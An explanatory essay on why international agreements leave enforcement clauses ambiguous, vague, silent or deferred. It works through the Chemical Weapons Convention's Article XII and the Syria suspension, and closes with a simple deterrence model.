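# Deliberately ambiguous enforcement language in international agreements

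## What enforcement clauses do and why some are left unclear

An enforcement clause in an international agreement sets out what the other parties may do to a state that breaks the rules, and who decides whether the state has broken them. Many agreements have no such clause. Others have one that two governments can read in opposite ways, or one that leaves the question to a future meeting. Hurried drafting explains some of these gaps, but negotiators intended many of them.

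Within a country, a creditor with a court judgment can call on bailiffs to enforce it, but states have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues point out in *The Concept of Legalization* (2000) that almost no international institution would count as law if law required a sovereign able to compel obedience. When states keep their agreements, they do so for other reasons. One is reciprocity: each party keeps its side while the others keep theirs. Another is reputation, since a government known for breaking promises finds it harder to make new agreements. A third is the threat of what lawyers call self-help, in which injured states respond to a breach themselves. They may suspend foreign aid to the offender or withdraw trade concessions equal to those they have lost. General international law requires such measures to be proportionate and restricts the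 use of force. It also gives standing to complain only to states injured by the breach, which is awkward when a breach harms every state a little.

### From breach to response

Enforcement takes four steps: detecting a possible breach, deciding that it is a breach, choosing a response, and carrying it out. Detection depends on verification, which is the gathering and checking of evidence on whether parties keep the agreement. The trigger is the event or finding that allows or requires a response. Responses range from a request for an explanation to sanctions or force. A clause has automaticity if the response follows from the trigger with no further decision.

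Cold War debates about arms control dwelt on detection. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He examined four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, sets out Iklé's reasoning, from a 1961 article, on why the difference between the last two matters. If the worst a cheat can expect is that its victim rearms to the old level, it gains if nobody notices and loses little if somebody does. To deter cheating, the other parties must show beforehand that they would accept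 heavier defence spending and a sharper military contest.

Drafters can leave the wording open at any of the steps. For detection, a text may provide for inspections without fixing where or when, or leave unclear whose evidence counts. The second gap has caused trouble. Roberts recounts that many American allies lost trust in U.S. evidence after the Reagan administration failed to win support for its charge that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. He adds that some governments must find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to agree to penalties.

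Deciding what counts as a breach is easy for a ban on nuclear tests, because a test either happened or did not. It is much harder for biological weapons, because defensive work is lawful, offensive work is not, and the boundary between them is unclear. A text may also leave the threatened response unspecified, as the UN Security Council did when it warned Iraq of "serious consequences" in Resolution 1441 of 2002. Or it may permit sanctions without obliging anyone to impose them, which leaves enforcement to whoever feels threatened. By Roberts's account, Middle Eastern parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's breach of it, and East Asian states took little in Iraq's.

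Leaving one enforcement step undefined can stall the others. For example, an exact schedule of penalties has little effect if nobody has the power to find that a breach occurred.

### Ambiguity, vagueness, silence and deferral

A treaty might cap each party's stock of a toxic chemical at 100 tonnes and set up a commission of the parties to run it. Its drafters can leave the consequences of a breach open in several ways, and the way they choose determines what the parties will later argue about.

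A clause is ambiguous when it has two distinct readings. An example is "A party above the cap loses its vote and forfeits its deliveries if the Commission so decides." The condition may apply to both penalties or only to the forfeiture, in which case the party loses its vote automatically. A well-known real case is Security Council Resolution 242, adopted after the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. The English text calls for Israel's withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", while the French text refers to *the* occupied territories, which suggests all of them. Byers (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, cites a French account in which some delegates would accept only the English text and others only the French.

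A vague clause, such as "The parties shall take proportionate measures against a serious breach", has one meaning but no clear boundary. If the limit is 100 tonnes, few people would call 101 a serious breach or deny that 1,000 is one, but they could disagree in good faith about 130. Such words work well enough in national law because courts clarify their boundaries case by case. Between states, as Abbott and colleagues note, the interpreters are mostly the governments whose conduct the words are meant to govern.

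A treaty is silent on enforcement if, for example, it provides that "No party shall hold more than 100 tonnes" but includes no provision for what happens if a party exceeds that limit. The 1979 convention against hostage-taking has a similar gap. Its negotiators met after Israel's 1976 raid on Entebbe airport in Uganda to free hostages, and Byers describes how they agreed on a text that neither grants nor denies a right to use force for such a rescue.

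A deferral clause leaves enforcement measures to be agreed later, as in "The parties shall agree on measures against a party in breach at their first annual meeting." Unlike silence, it obliges the parties to return to the question, and it usually specifies a body or a date for doing so. Until they agree on measures, an injured party has little more to rely on than it would under a text that doesn't mention them.

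Diplomats speak of *constructive ambiguity* when negotiators deliberately choose wording with two or more possible readings so that parties who disagree can all accept the text. Writers generally credit the phrase to Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State who mediated between Egypt and Israel after the war of 1973. According to accounts of those talks, he often used it to explain his method. This is decent evidence that he popularised the phrase but weaker evidence that he coined it, since writers tend to repeat the attribution without giving a dated first use. The practice is certainly older, as Resolution 242 shows. The label has not always been standard among lawyers. Byers wrote of "intentional ambiguity" in 2004, and the update of his article, *Still agreeing to disagree* (2021), has "constructive ambiguity" in its subtitle. The word "constructive" can also make the practice sound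 better than it is. According to the online essay *against clarity again with some stebbing*, the philosopher Dražen Pehar thinks Kissinger himself recognised its risks, including that a stronger or better-informed side may exploit the unclear words.

Byers gives several reasons why negotiators choose ambiguous wording. A state that is losing a point may push for unclear wording to soften the loss. When the sides are evenly matched and deadlocked, an ambiguous text lets each claim victory at home, apply its own reading afterwards, and keep its position intact for the next negotiation. Abbott and colleagues likewise treat imprecision in treaties as generally a deliberate choice under political constraints rather than a drafting failure. They observe that states settle for looser arrangements where they dispute the norms and guard their autonomy closely. A penalty clause directly affects that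 autonomy, so loose wording in such clauses is unsurprising.

Intent is hard to prove, because plenty of ambiguity is accidental. Delegates work on complicated questions under time pressure. Byers usually infers intent from a contradiction too obvious for trained lawyers to have missed, or from a short text that still allows both readings after weeks of bargaining. These inferences are often good, but the evidence is circumstantial.

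### Obligation, precision and delegation

Whether an international agreement is legally binding depends on what its parties intended. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever it is called, and requires its parties to perform it in good faith. States that want no legal obligation usually make this clear. The parties to the 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security, for example, specified that it could not be registered with the UN as a treaty.

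Breaching a binding agreement opens the way to legal claims and remedies, while breaching a non-binding one permits only criticism and political remedies. Abbott and colleagues admit that, when they wrote, research was still needed on whether this distinction changes much in practice, at least where no court or similar body has authority. States choose carefully between the two forms, which suggests that governments believe it does.

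Binding force is one of three dimensions of what their article calls legalization. *Obligation* is how legally binding a rule is. *Precision* is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. *Delegation* is how much authority the parties have given third parties to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Each can vary independently, as these classifications from the article show.

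| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Original competition rules of the European Economic Community | High | Low | High |
| US–Soviet arms control treaties | High | High | Low |
| 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act | Low | High | Low |

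The article concedes that its two-way coding is crude, and elsewhere it calls the Helsinki text only "moderately precise". The combinations are still useful to anyone drafting an enforcement clause. Low precision does limited damage when delegation is high. For example, European courts and the Community's own institutions developed loosely worded competition rules into a rich body of law. When both precision and delegation are low, each party judges its own case. Arms control treaties typically define the forbidden conduct in detail but leave the parties to decide whether a breach has occurred.

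A legally binding commitment can constrain a party less than it appears to. Most arms control agreements allow a party to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and that party alone judges whether this has happened.

A precise rule does not always restrain behavior. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. Telling them to "drive slowly" may slow them down, but a precise limit of 55 will not. The three dimensions Abbott and colleagues use describe the form of rules and deliberately leave out whether states comply.

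### What applies when a treaty is silent

When a treaty leaves a gap, the Vienna Convention supplies default rules on how to read the treaty and on what a breach permits. The convention came into force in 1980 and had 118 parties as of February 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. It codifies a good deal of customary law, which can bind states that never joined.

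Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, the general rule of interpretation, requires interpreters to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They must also consider later agreements between the parties about the meaning, and later practice that establishes such an agreement. Article 32 lets them use supplementary material, including the treaty's preparatory work and the circumstances of its conclusion, to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31. They may use this material to determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. Because the negotiating record can therefore help determine what an ambiguous clause means, a delegation that accepts one has reason to care about what it and its opponents write during the talks.

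Article 60 deals with breach, but only with *material* breach: a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow, or the breaking of a rule that is "essential" to what the treaty is meant to achieve. "Essential" is itself a vague word. If the treaty has two parties, a material breach by one entitles the other to invoke it as a ground for ending the treaty or suspending it in whole or in part. With more parties, the options are narrower:

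- All the other parties, acting unanimously, may suspend or end the treaty, either towards the offender alone or among everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may invoke it to suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
- Any other party may invoke it to suspend the treaty for itself, if the treaty is of a kind where one party's material breach radically changes the position of every party as regards further performance.

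An arms limit is an obvious candidate for the last of these, because one state's secret stockpile changes the calculations of all the others. In each case, though, the remedy is release from the agreement. The injured state may again build what it had promised not to build, which is roughly the restorative response that Iklé thought too weak to deter. Article 60 does not provide for fines or inspections, or oblige anyone to act. It also leaves intact whatever the treaty itself provides for a breach, so drafters can write in something stronger.

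The procedure is slow. A state that wants to suspend or end a treaty under these rules must notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object. If one objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. After twelve months without a solution, either side may ask for a conciliation commission, which has a year from its formation to report. The report is not binding, and it comes more than two years after the objection if every stage runs to its limit. A state that waits can also lose the right to invoke a breach. Under Article 45, this happens if the state knows of the breach and accepts by its conduct that the treaty continues.

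### The Security Council and the veto

The UN Security Council is the nearest thing to central enforcement. It has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under the UN Charter, it can impose sanctions or authorise force against a threat to the peace, and its decisions bind all UN members. Such a decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it, but not by abstaining.

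The Council has used its powers to real effect. Abbott and colleagues cite the weapons inspections, destruction of weapons and compensation that it imposed on Iraq, and the criminal tribunals that it created for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. Treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons also make it the last resort in cases of breach or withdrawal. Roberts thinks the value of this arrangement depends on whether the major powers see enough of a stake in arms control to cooperate when a breach also threatens the peace. Any of the five permanent members can block Council sanctions against itself or an ally, so a clause that only refers breaches to the Council gives a permanent member control over the response to its own breach.

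## How to find what an enforcement clause leaves open

To find what an enforcement clause leaves open, put five questions to it and write down the treaty's own words in answer to each.

1. Who decides that a breach has occurred? It may be a court, a committee, the parties voting together, or each party for itself. If a body decides by vote, its voting rule is part of the answer.
2. By what standard? This covers both how grave the conduct must be and how strong the evidence must be.
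3. What response follows?
4. Is the response a duty or a permission?
5. By when must it come?

The analyst writes "none" for any question the text does not answer. The vague clause in the chemical cap example reads, "The parties shall take proportionate measures against a serious breach." It firmly answers the fourth question, because "shall" creates a duty. But it names nobody to decide whether a breach has occurred, its only standard is "serious", its response is whatever counts as "proportionate", and it sets no deadline. A government that preferred to do nothing could call the breach minor, send a letter of protest, or reply a year later that it was still studying the matter. In each case, it would have a respectable argument that it had kept its duty.

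An enforcement clause read on its own can seem to leave more open than it does, because other parts of the agreement often supply what it omits. Voting rules are usually in the provisions on institutions, and deadlines may be in an annex.

### Drafting devices

A body that must "consider" a breach meets its obligation by discussing it. In November 2025, the members of the chemical weapons treaty wanted their smaller council to be able to act on a question, so they gave it authority "to consider and decide". The words "and decide" give it that power. The British government rested part of its legal case for the Iraq war on the same distinction, because Resolution 1441 provided only that the Security Council would "consider" a further Iraqi failure to comply.

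The word "endeavour" weakens a duty without removing it. Grandits (2023), in *Discretion in International Environmental Law*, distinguishes duties to achieve a result from duties to make an honest effort. To prove a breach of a duty of result, a complainant need only show that the state did not achieve the result. To prove a breach of a duty of effort, it must show that the state did less than it could have with its money and skills, which is much harder. Phrases such as "as far as possible and as appropriate", from the Convention on Biological Diversity, work in the same way. Grandits insists that the required level of effort is objective and not set by the state itself. She also warns that readers may take such provisions as non-binding.

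A single auxiliary verb can determine whether a sentence creates a duty. Article 4.4 of the Paris Agreement on climate change says that developed countries "should continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide absolute emission reduction targets". The final draft given to delegates on the last day of the 2015 conference had "shall". The United States objected because a legal duty to set such targets might have forced the president to seek the Senate's consent, and the conference secretariat read out the change to "should" in a list of technical corrections. The sentence concerns targets rather than penalties, but a drafter can make the same change in any enforcement clause.

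Other clauses impose a duty but let each party decide what it consists of. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 is the best-known case. If one ally suffers an armed attack, each of the others "will assist" it by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". The response is compulsory and must come "forthwith", so the fourth and fifth questions have clear answers, but the third does not. An ally that judged only medical supplies necessary could defend that choice from the text, even if its partners objected.

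Undefined thresholds affect the second question. The Espoo Convention on environmental assessment applies to projects "likely to cause a significant adverse transboundary impact" but does not define "significant". The Ramsar Convention asks its parties to promote the "wise use" of wetlands. Grandits found that governments and scholars interpret that phrase in terms of education, indigenous knowledge, reducing poverty, and balancing nature against the economy, and she thinks none of these interpretations is wrong.

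Contradictory provisions are rarer. Byers points to the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, under which members "may" exclude plants from patents but "shall" protect plant varieties by patents, by an effective system of their own, or by both. He thinks this leaves it unclear whether a state can deny plants such protection altogether. The contradiction is perhaps milder than he suggests, because a state could refuse patents and set up a separate system, and the dispute would then be over what counts as "effective". His starker example is a pair of resolutions on Korea that the UN General Assembly adopted under one number on a single day in 1975. The first called the armistice indispensable to peace, and the second ruled out a durable peace while the armistice stayed as it was.

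Treaties usually have several official languages, and the versions can differ on enforcement. The difference in Resolution 242 concerned territory, but a smaller one in the Chemical Weapons Convention concerns who decides whether states have complied. In English, its Conference of the States Parties "shall review compliance". In the French text of a 2023 decision, as circulated by the United Nations, the Conference "détermine" (determines) how far states respect the Convention, which sounds more like a power to rule on the matter. There is no evidence that anyone planned this, and it may only be a translator's choice. Under the Vienna Convention, interpreters should look for the meaning that best reconciles differing versions in light of the treaty's purpose.

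Silence is the easiest device to miss because there is no odd wording to notice. This is the main reason to write "none" beside a question the clause doesn't cover, instead of skipping it.

### Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 parties and bans the making, holding and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) consists of the Conference, where the parties meet; a 41-member Executive Council, which they elect; and a secretariat under a Director-General, which carries out inspections. The convention's enforcement clause is Article XII, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*. Its first paragraph imposes a duty on the Conference, which "shall take the necessary measures" to ensure compliance, as set out in three further paragraphs.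 Applying the five questions to Article XII gives these answers.

| Question | Paragraph 2: loss of rights | Paragraph 3: collective measures | Paragraph 4: referral to the UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Council makes a request of the state; the Conference acts if the state fails to meet it | The Conference | The Conference |
| By what standard? | "Problems with regard to its compliance", then failure to fulfil the request | "Serious damage to the object and purpose" of the treaty may result | "Particular gravity" |
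| What response? | Restriction or suspension of "rights and privileges", among other things | Unspecified measures by the parties | The matter goes to the General Assembly and the Security Council |
| Duty or permission? | Permission | Permission to recommend | Duty |
| By when? | The Council sets a date for the offender; none for the Conference | None | None |

The clause opens with "shall", but most of the provisions that follow use "may". The Conference's only firm duty is to refer cases that it has judged grave enough, and a different organisation then decides how to respond.

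Paragraph 2 is the best-drafted part because it does not require anyone to prove a breach. The Council needs only a problem with compliance to make a request, and the trigger for suspension is the state's failure to meet that request in time. That failure is far easier to establish than what happened in a military laboratory.

The largest gap concerns the first question. *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) calls the treaty "relatively vague" about who determines whether an act complied with it. Some negotiators insisted that each state should judge for itself, while others expected the Council to decide. Trapp infers from the voting rules that the Council has this power. The Council decides matters of substance by two thirds of all its members, with no veto, whereas the Conference must first try for consensus. The inference is sensible, but an accused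 state could dispute it.

### What happened over Syria

Syria joined the Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. A joint mission of the OPCW and the UN removed the chemical weapons that Syria declared. The Security Council backed the removal plan with Resolution 2118, in which it decided to impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the chapter on sanctions and force, if anyone used chemical weapons in Syria. These measures weren't automatic, because the resolution named none and set no date, and choosing one would take another vote. When Western governments put sanctions to a vote in February 2017, Russia and China vetoed them.

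By 2014, there were new reports of toxic attacks. The Director-General set up a fact-finding mission with Syria's consent, and in 2015 the Security Council created a joint investigation to identify those responsible. The investigators blamed Syrian forces for some of the attacks, and Russian vetoes then ended their mandate in November 2017. That same month, the Executive Council considered two rival drafts and agreed on neither. Iran and Russia questioned the investigators' work in their draft, while the United States and three other countries blamed the Syrian government in theirs for an attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun.

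In June 2018, a special session of the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's secretariat identify perpetrators in Syria. *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance* (Trapp and Tang 2021) reports that some of the states that voted no wanted to shield Syria, but others raised legal objections. Cuba argued that the OPCW was a purely technical body and that grave cases belonged with the UN. India thought the decision gave the Director-General powers that upset the treaty's balance. The negotiators had not settled who decides, and a quarter of a century later states were arguing about it again, during a war.

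The secretariat's new team also had to choose a standard of proof, because Article XII sets none. It chose "reasonable grounds", a common test in international inquiries. In April 2020, it reported reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had carried out chemical attacks in March 2017. The team had no authority to declare Syria in breach, so it left that conclusion to the Council.

From that point, paragraph 2 worked as written. In July 2020, the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its hidden weapons and production sites and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. According to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, 29 members voted for this, 3 voted against, and 9 abstained. A two-thirds majority of the 41 members is 28, so the request passed with one vote to spare. Syria missed the deadline, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended its rights to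 vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office. This was the first time the OPCW had acted under Article XII.

The count in the Conference shows that a voting rule can decide the outcome. Asharq Al-Awsat reported 87 votes in favour, 15 against and 34 abstentions (Trapp and Tang give 85 in favour). The Conference needs two thirds of members "present and voting". Without the abstentions, the motion had 85 per cent. If the rule had counted them, it would have had 64 per cent and failed.

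The suspension came four years after the attacks but only nine months after the Council's request. Most of the delay came while states fought over who could name the culprit, which the text had left open. The Council's working practice also contributed. It could have outvoted objectors from the beginning, but for some fifteen years it chose to work by consensus, a habit that one observer quoted by Trapp called a "culture of deferral". A reader who applies the five questions should therefore also check how the named body has behaved, because its voting rule is a poor predictor of what will happen if the body doesn't use it.

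The penalty was light, and Syria remained a member. Syria Direct noted at the time that the treaty does not allow expulsion. In November 2023, the Director-General still reported that Syria had completed none of the required measures. The Conference then turned to the other two paragraphs. In the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2023), it found that Syria's conduct had caused "serious damage" to the treaty's purpose. It listed the conduct but did not explain what makes damage serious. It recommended that members block the supply of chemical precursors and equipment to Syria "in accordance with national laws" and assist criminal investigations. Newsday reported the vote as 69 to 10 with 45 abstentions, so many of the governments meant to apply the measures had declined to endorse them.

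In the same decision, the Conference carried out its duty of referral. It found the situation one of "particular gravity", had a copy of the decision sent to the UN Secretary-General, and urged the Security Council to take "appropriate actions". By then the Council had been receiving OPCW reports on Syria for years. At the meeting that followed, according to the United Nations, Syria's representative said his country had destroyed its whole stockpile, and the United Arab Emirates warned that the measures would worsen the humanitarian situation. No sanctions followed. Paragraph 4 provides only for referral to the Council, where Syria's ally held a veto.

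An enforcement clause can leave open how a penalty ends as well as how it begins. Under paragraph 2, a suspension lasts until the state "undertakes the necessary action" to conform, and "undertakes" could mean either starting the action or finishing it. In 2021, the Conference chose the strict reading and suspended Syria until the Director-General reported all the measures complete. Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. The Conference then allowed the Council to restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made", but added that this set no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). In February 2026, the OPCW still could not regard Syria's declaration as accurate and complete (OPCW, 2026). The Council nevertheless restored Syria's rights in July, by consensus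 according to DW. *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (Associated Press, 2026) mentions dozens of previously undeclared chemical bombs and rockets that had been revealed by May.

The suspension probably didn't cause any of this. Syria ignored it for more than three years and began cooperating only when its government changed, which happened for other reasons. But the suspension did give the members something to offer the new authorities in return for access.

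### Telling deliberate openness from carelessness

Anyone who proposes to close a gap should first find out whether it was deliberate. Delegates may welcome the correction of an oversight, but closing a deliberate gap reopens the dispute it was meant to avoid. Four kinds of evidence can help show whether a gap was deliberate, and they differ considerably in strength.

Successive drafts are the easiest evidence to check. A draft of the Convention on Migratory Species provided that states "shall" protect the habitats of endangered species, and Grandits reports that the United States and many others pushed for "endeavour to" instead. This proves that negotiators saw the stronger wording and that some wanted it removed, but not that those who gave way agreed on what the weaker wording meant. Drafts can also mislead readers about why wording changed. In Paris, the record shows "shall" becoming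 "should" within hours. American officials described "shall" as a mistake, which would make the change a correction, but a suspicious reader could call it a disguised concession, and the drafts are consistent with both explanations.

Statements made at adoption are public and dated, so they prove what a government wanted on the record that day. But delegates address them to courts and voters at home as well as to each other, and one state's reading does not bind the others unless they accept it. If two governments state opposite readings of a clause in each other's hearing when they adopt it, that is good evidence that both knew it was open. The Cuban and Indian statements of 2018 are weaker evidence of this, because they show how those governments read the Chemical Weapons Convention at the height of the Syrian dispute and very little about what its drafters intended in 1992.

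Memoirs and insiders' accounts can reveal motives that documents leave out. The French account of Resolution 242 that Byers relies on, by the diplomat and lawyer Guy de Lacharrière, says that the ambiguity was introduced and kept at Israel's very pressing request, and that it could be seen as a way for Israel to limit a defeat. Comparing the English and French texts would not reveal this. But such accounts usually appear years later and come from one delegation, whose members have reasons to present confusion as skill or a defeat as a compromise. An account is more credible when a former opponent confirms it.

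The best evidence that an ambiguity is deliberate is a clearer draft that the delegates considered and rejected. It rules out carelessness on that point, because they cannot have overlooked a question they voted on or bargained over. It does not show that they adopted the opposite rule, since they may simply have failed to agree, or some may have thought the text already covered the point. The British government drew that inference about Resolution 1441, arguing that it required no further decision before the use of force because the Security Council had rejected a proposal to require one. A clear formula that the drafters knew but did not use is weaker evidence. A year before the North Atlantic Treaty, five of its future members had promised one another in the Brussels Treaty "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power". With that model available, the North Atlantic Treaty's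 phrase "such action as it deems necessary" can hardly be an accident.

The text itself may also contain clues. Byers considers the ambiguity in the plant patents clause deliberate, partly because the parties agreed in the same paragraph to review the clause after four years. Parties seldom schedule a review of a question they think they have settled, but treaties also contain routine review clauses, so the planned review is at most a hint.

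Drafters can leave a clause open on purpose even when they don't disagree about it, because they want it to be flexible. The World Heritage Convention provides for protective measures "as appropriate for each country", and Grandits describes how this wording let the convention's committee call for army protection of national parks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo during a war that no drafter had foreseen. A wish for flexibility often explains a vague standard, but it seldom explains a clause with two sharply opposed readings.

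On this evidence, the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention probably left open who determines a breach on purpose, or at least knew they had left it open. Trapp advised negotiators during the talks, so his report that they disagreed has some of the weight of an insider's account. The final text adopts neither side's position. Trapp does not claim, however, that the gap was deliberate. Finding a rejected draft that expressly gave the Council the power to determine breaches would nearly settle whether it was.

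## Deciding whether to leave enforcement open

Leaving enforcement open can make an agreement easier to break, but settling it can lead some states not to sign or even prevent an agreement altogether. To weigh these risks, a drafter needs some idea of how much a state could gain from a breach and how many states a clear penalty would keep out.

### Reasons for leaving it open

Open wording can persuade states to sign. As Chayes and Chayes (1993) point out in *On Compliance*, a state that doubts whether it or its partners can comply may refuse strict rules but accept looser ones. They think the resulting agreement may be the start of more serious work on the problem, though critics often dismiss it as a lowest common denominator.

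Negotiators may also know too little to write a good rule. When governments signed the Vienna ozone convention in 1985, they promised little more than to cooperate on research and policy. As scientists came to agree that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to halve their use of these chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 to stop using them by that year. This example concerns limits on chemicals, but the same reasoning applies to penalties. A schedule of penalties written before anyone has seen a breach may be too harsh on minor breaches and too lenient on serious ones. Detailed rules also create loopholes, because lawyers tend to read a list as excluding whatever it omits.

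Some governments want to avoid a fight at home. The change from "shall" to "should" in the Paris Agreement spared the American president a possible battle in the Senate. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, describe a less respectable version of this motive in trade policy. In a recession, an industry may offer leaders more political support for protecting it from imports than they would lose among other voters. Because leaders cannot predict when this will happen, they agree on penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can cheat when the pressure is strong. An unclear penalty would serve them equally well, and no minister would have to defend a low figure in public.

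A government may also want to keep its own freedom to act, because it may later break the rule itself or have to punish an ally for doing so. In the 1970s, the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos while it modified them, although its first strategic arms agreement with the Soviet Union banned deliberate concealment that hindered verification. An automatic penalty for concealment would have been awkward for the United States.

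Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, adds an economic reason that applies even to honest governments. In a domestic contract, damages transfer money from the violator to the victim. Sanctions between states rarely compensate the victim in this way. A violator that loses its reputation is worse off, but its victim gains little or nothing. Suppose that a stricter clause cuts the chance of a breach from 20 to 10 per cent but raises the violator's loss from the sanction from 10 to 30. The expected loss from sanctions then rises from 2 to 3, so the parties as a group benefit only if preventing a breach is worth more than 10 to them. Guzman's own subject is binding form, dispute settlement and monitoring, but the reasoning extends to penalties. It depends on the absence of money damages, which states almost never write into their agreements, a reluctance Guzman calls "something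 of a puzzle".

### Reasons for settling it

Leaving an enforcement clause open postpones a dispute, often to a worse time. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention ended up arguing about who could name a violator while Syrian forces were using chemical weapons.

Unclear rules also invite states to test them. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to place their early-warning radars "along the periphery" of their territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes report speculation that the earlier radars were a deliberate test and that American silence encouraged the Soviet Union to go further. This is unproven, but the Soviet government eventually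 admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a breach and agreed to eliminate it.

Parties with different readings may also prepare for different agreements. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space and adopted a reading of the ABM treaty that would have allowed it to develop and test them fully. Congress insisted on the narrower traditional reading. The administration then set up a legal unit to check each planned test against classified rules, and on that basis maintained that it was complying with the narrower reading too. No Soviet lawyer had seen the rules. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

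That dispute concerned what the treaty banned, but an unclear penalty can mislead planners in the same way. In the chemical cap example, the clause could mean that a violator loses its vote automatically or only if the Commission so decides. A government that thinks the loss is automatic may feel safe enough to cut spending on protective equipment. Its rival, expecting friends on the Commission to block any penalty, may build up its chemical stock. Each could act on a reasonable reading for years, and the first breach would then catch at least one of them unprepared.

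### The deterrence condition

How much an open clause weakens deterrence depends on the numbers. Downs and colleagues give the basic requirement: a punishment must cost the violator at least as much as it could gain from the breach. The punishment need not resemble the offence or equal the harm to the victim. But a government considering a breach knows that it may escape detection, and that the others may do nothing even if they detect it. It will discount the punishment for both chances. The threat of a response therefore deters a breach when

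**d × r × S > G**

where *d* is the chance of detection, *r* is the chance that a response follows detection, *S* is the cost of that response to the violator, and *G* is the gain from the breach.

Suppose that G is 10, d is 0.8 and S is 30. The expected loss from a breach is 0.8 × 30 × r, or 24r, which exceeds 10 only if r is above about 0.42. A clear clause that the parties can be trusted to apply might put r well above that level. If the clause is unclear, governments' estimates of r might range from 0.3 to 0.6. A government that estimates r at 0.3 expects to lose 7.2 for a gain of 10, so it cheats, while one that estimates it at 0.6 expects to lose 14.4 and complies. If the estimates are spread evenly over the range, about 39 per cent of governments are below the threshold, even though the middle estimate of 0.45 gives an expected loss of 10.8, which is enough to deter a breach.

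Better inspections would not solve this problem. For a government that puts r at 0.3, the expected penalty is only 9 even if detection is certain. Deterring it with d at 0.8 would require a penalty of about 42 instead of 30.

The same unclear wording can be harmless or ruinous to an agreement, depending on the gain from a breach. In the next table, d and S stay the same, and estimates of r are again spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.6.

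| Gain from a breach (G) | r must exceed | Governments deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.29 | All |
| 10 | 0.42 | About 61 per cent |
| 15 | 0.63 | None |

Ambiguity can improve deterrence if the only clear clause available is weak. If G is 10 and everyone would know from a clear text that r is 0.35, every government would cheat, whereas the unclear text would still deter about 61 per cent of them. A drafter should therefore compare the unclear wording with the clear wording that the parties would accept, which may be much weaker than the drafter would like.

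The units are arbitrary, and G varies among real governments. The condition also assumes that a government weighs the benefits and drawbacks before breaking a rule, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that governments usually do this.

### Whether breaches are deliberate

Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to keep their treaties. Reassessing every commitment takes a lot of resources, so officials follow the established rule unless they have a strong reason not to. States also help to write the treaties they join, which usually reflect their interests to some extent, and officials feel some obligation to obey the law. They think deliberate violations are infrequent. Apparent breaches more often occur because the treaty's language is unclear, the state lacks the means to comply, or the required changes take time.

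Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on CFCs, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of these chemicals as required. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without technical help. When a state fails to comply for lack of means rather than by choice, a larger S has no effect.

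Chayes and Chayes treat a modest level of non-compliance as normal, much as police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. The United States listed Soviet arms control violations for years without seriously considering withdrawing from the ABM treaty, because the violations did not threaten the treaty's basic bargain.

Downs and colleagues reply that we can learn little about enforcement from good compliance unless we know how much the treaties required of their members. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestra's rehearsals by 75 per cent. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music. States may likewise choose easy treaties because they know they will not enforce hard ones.

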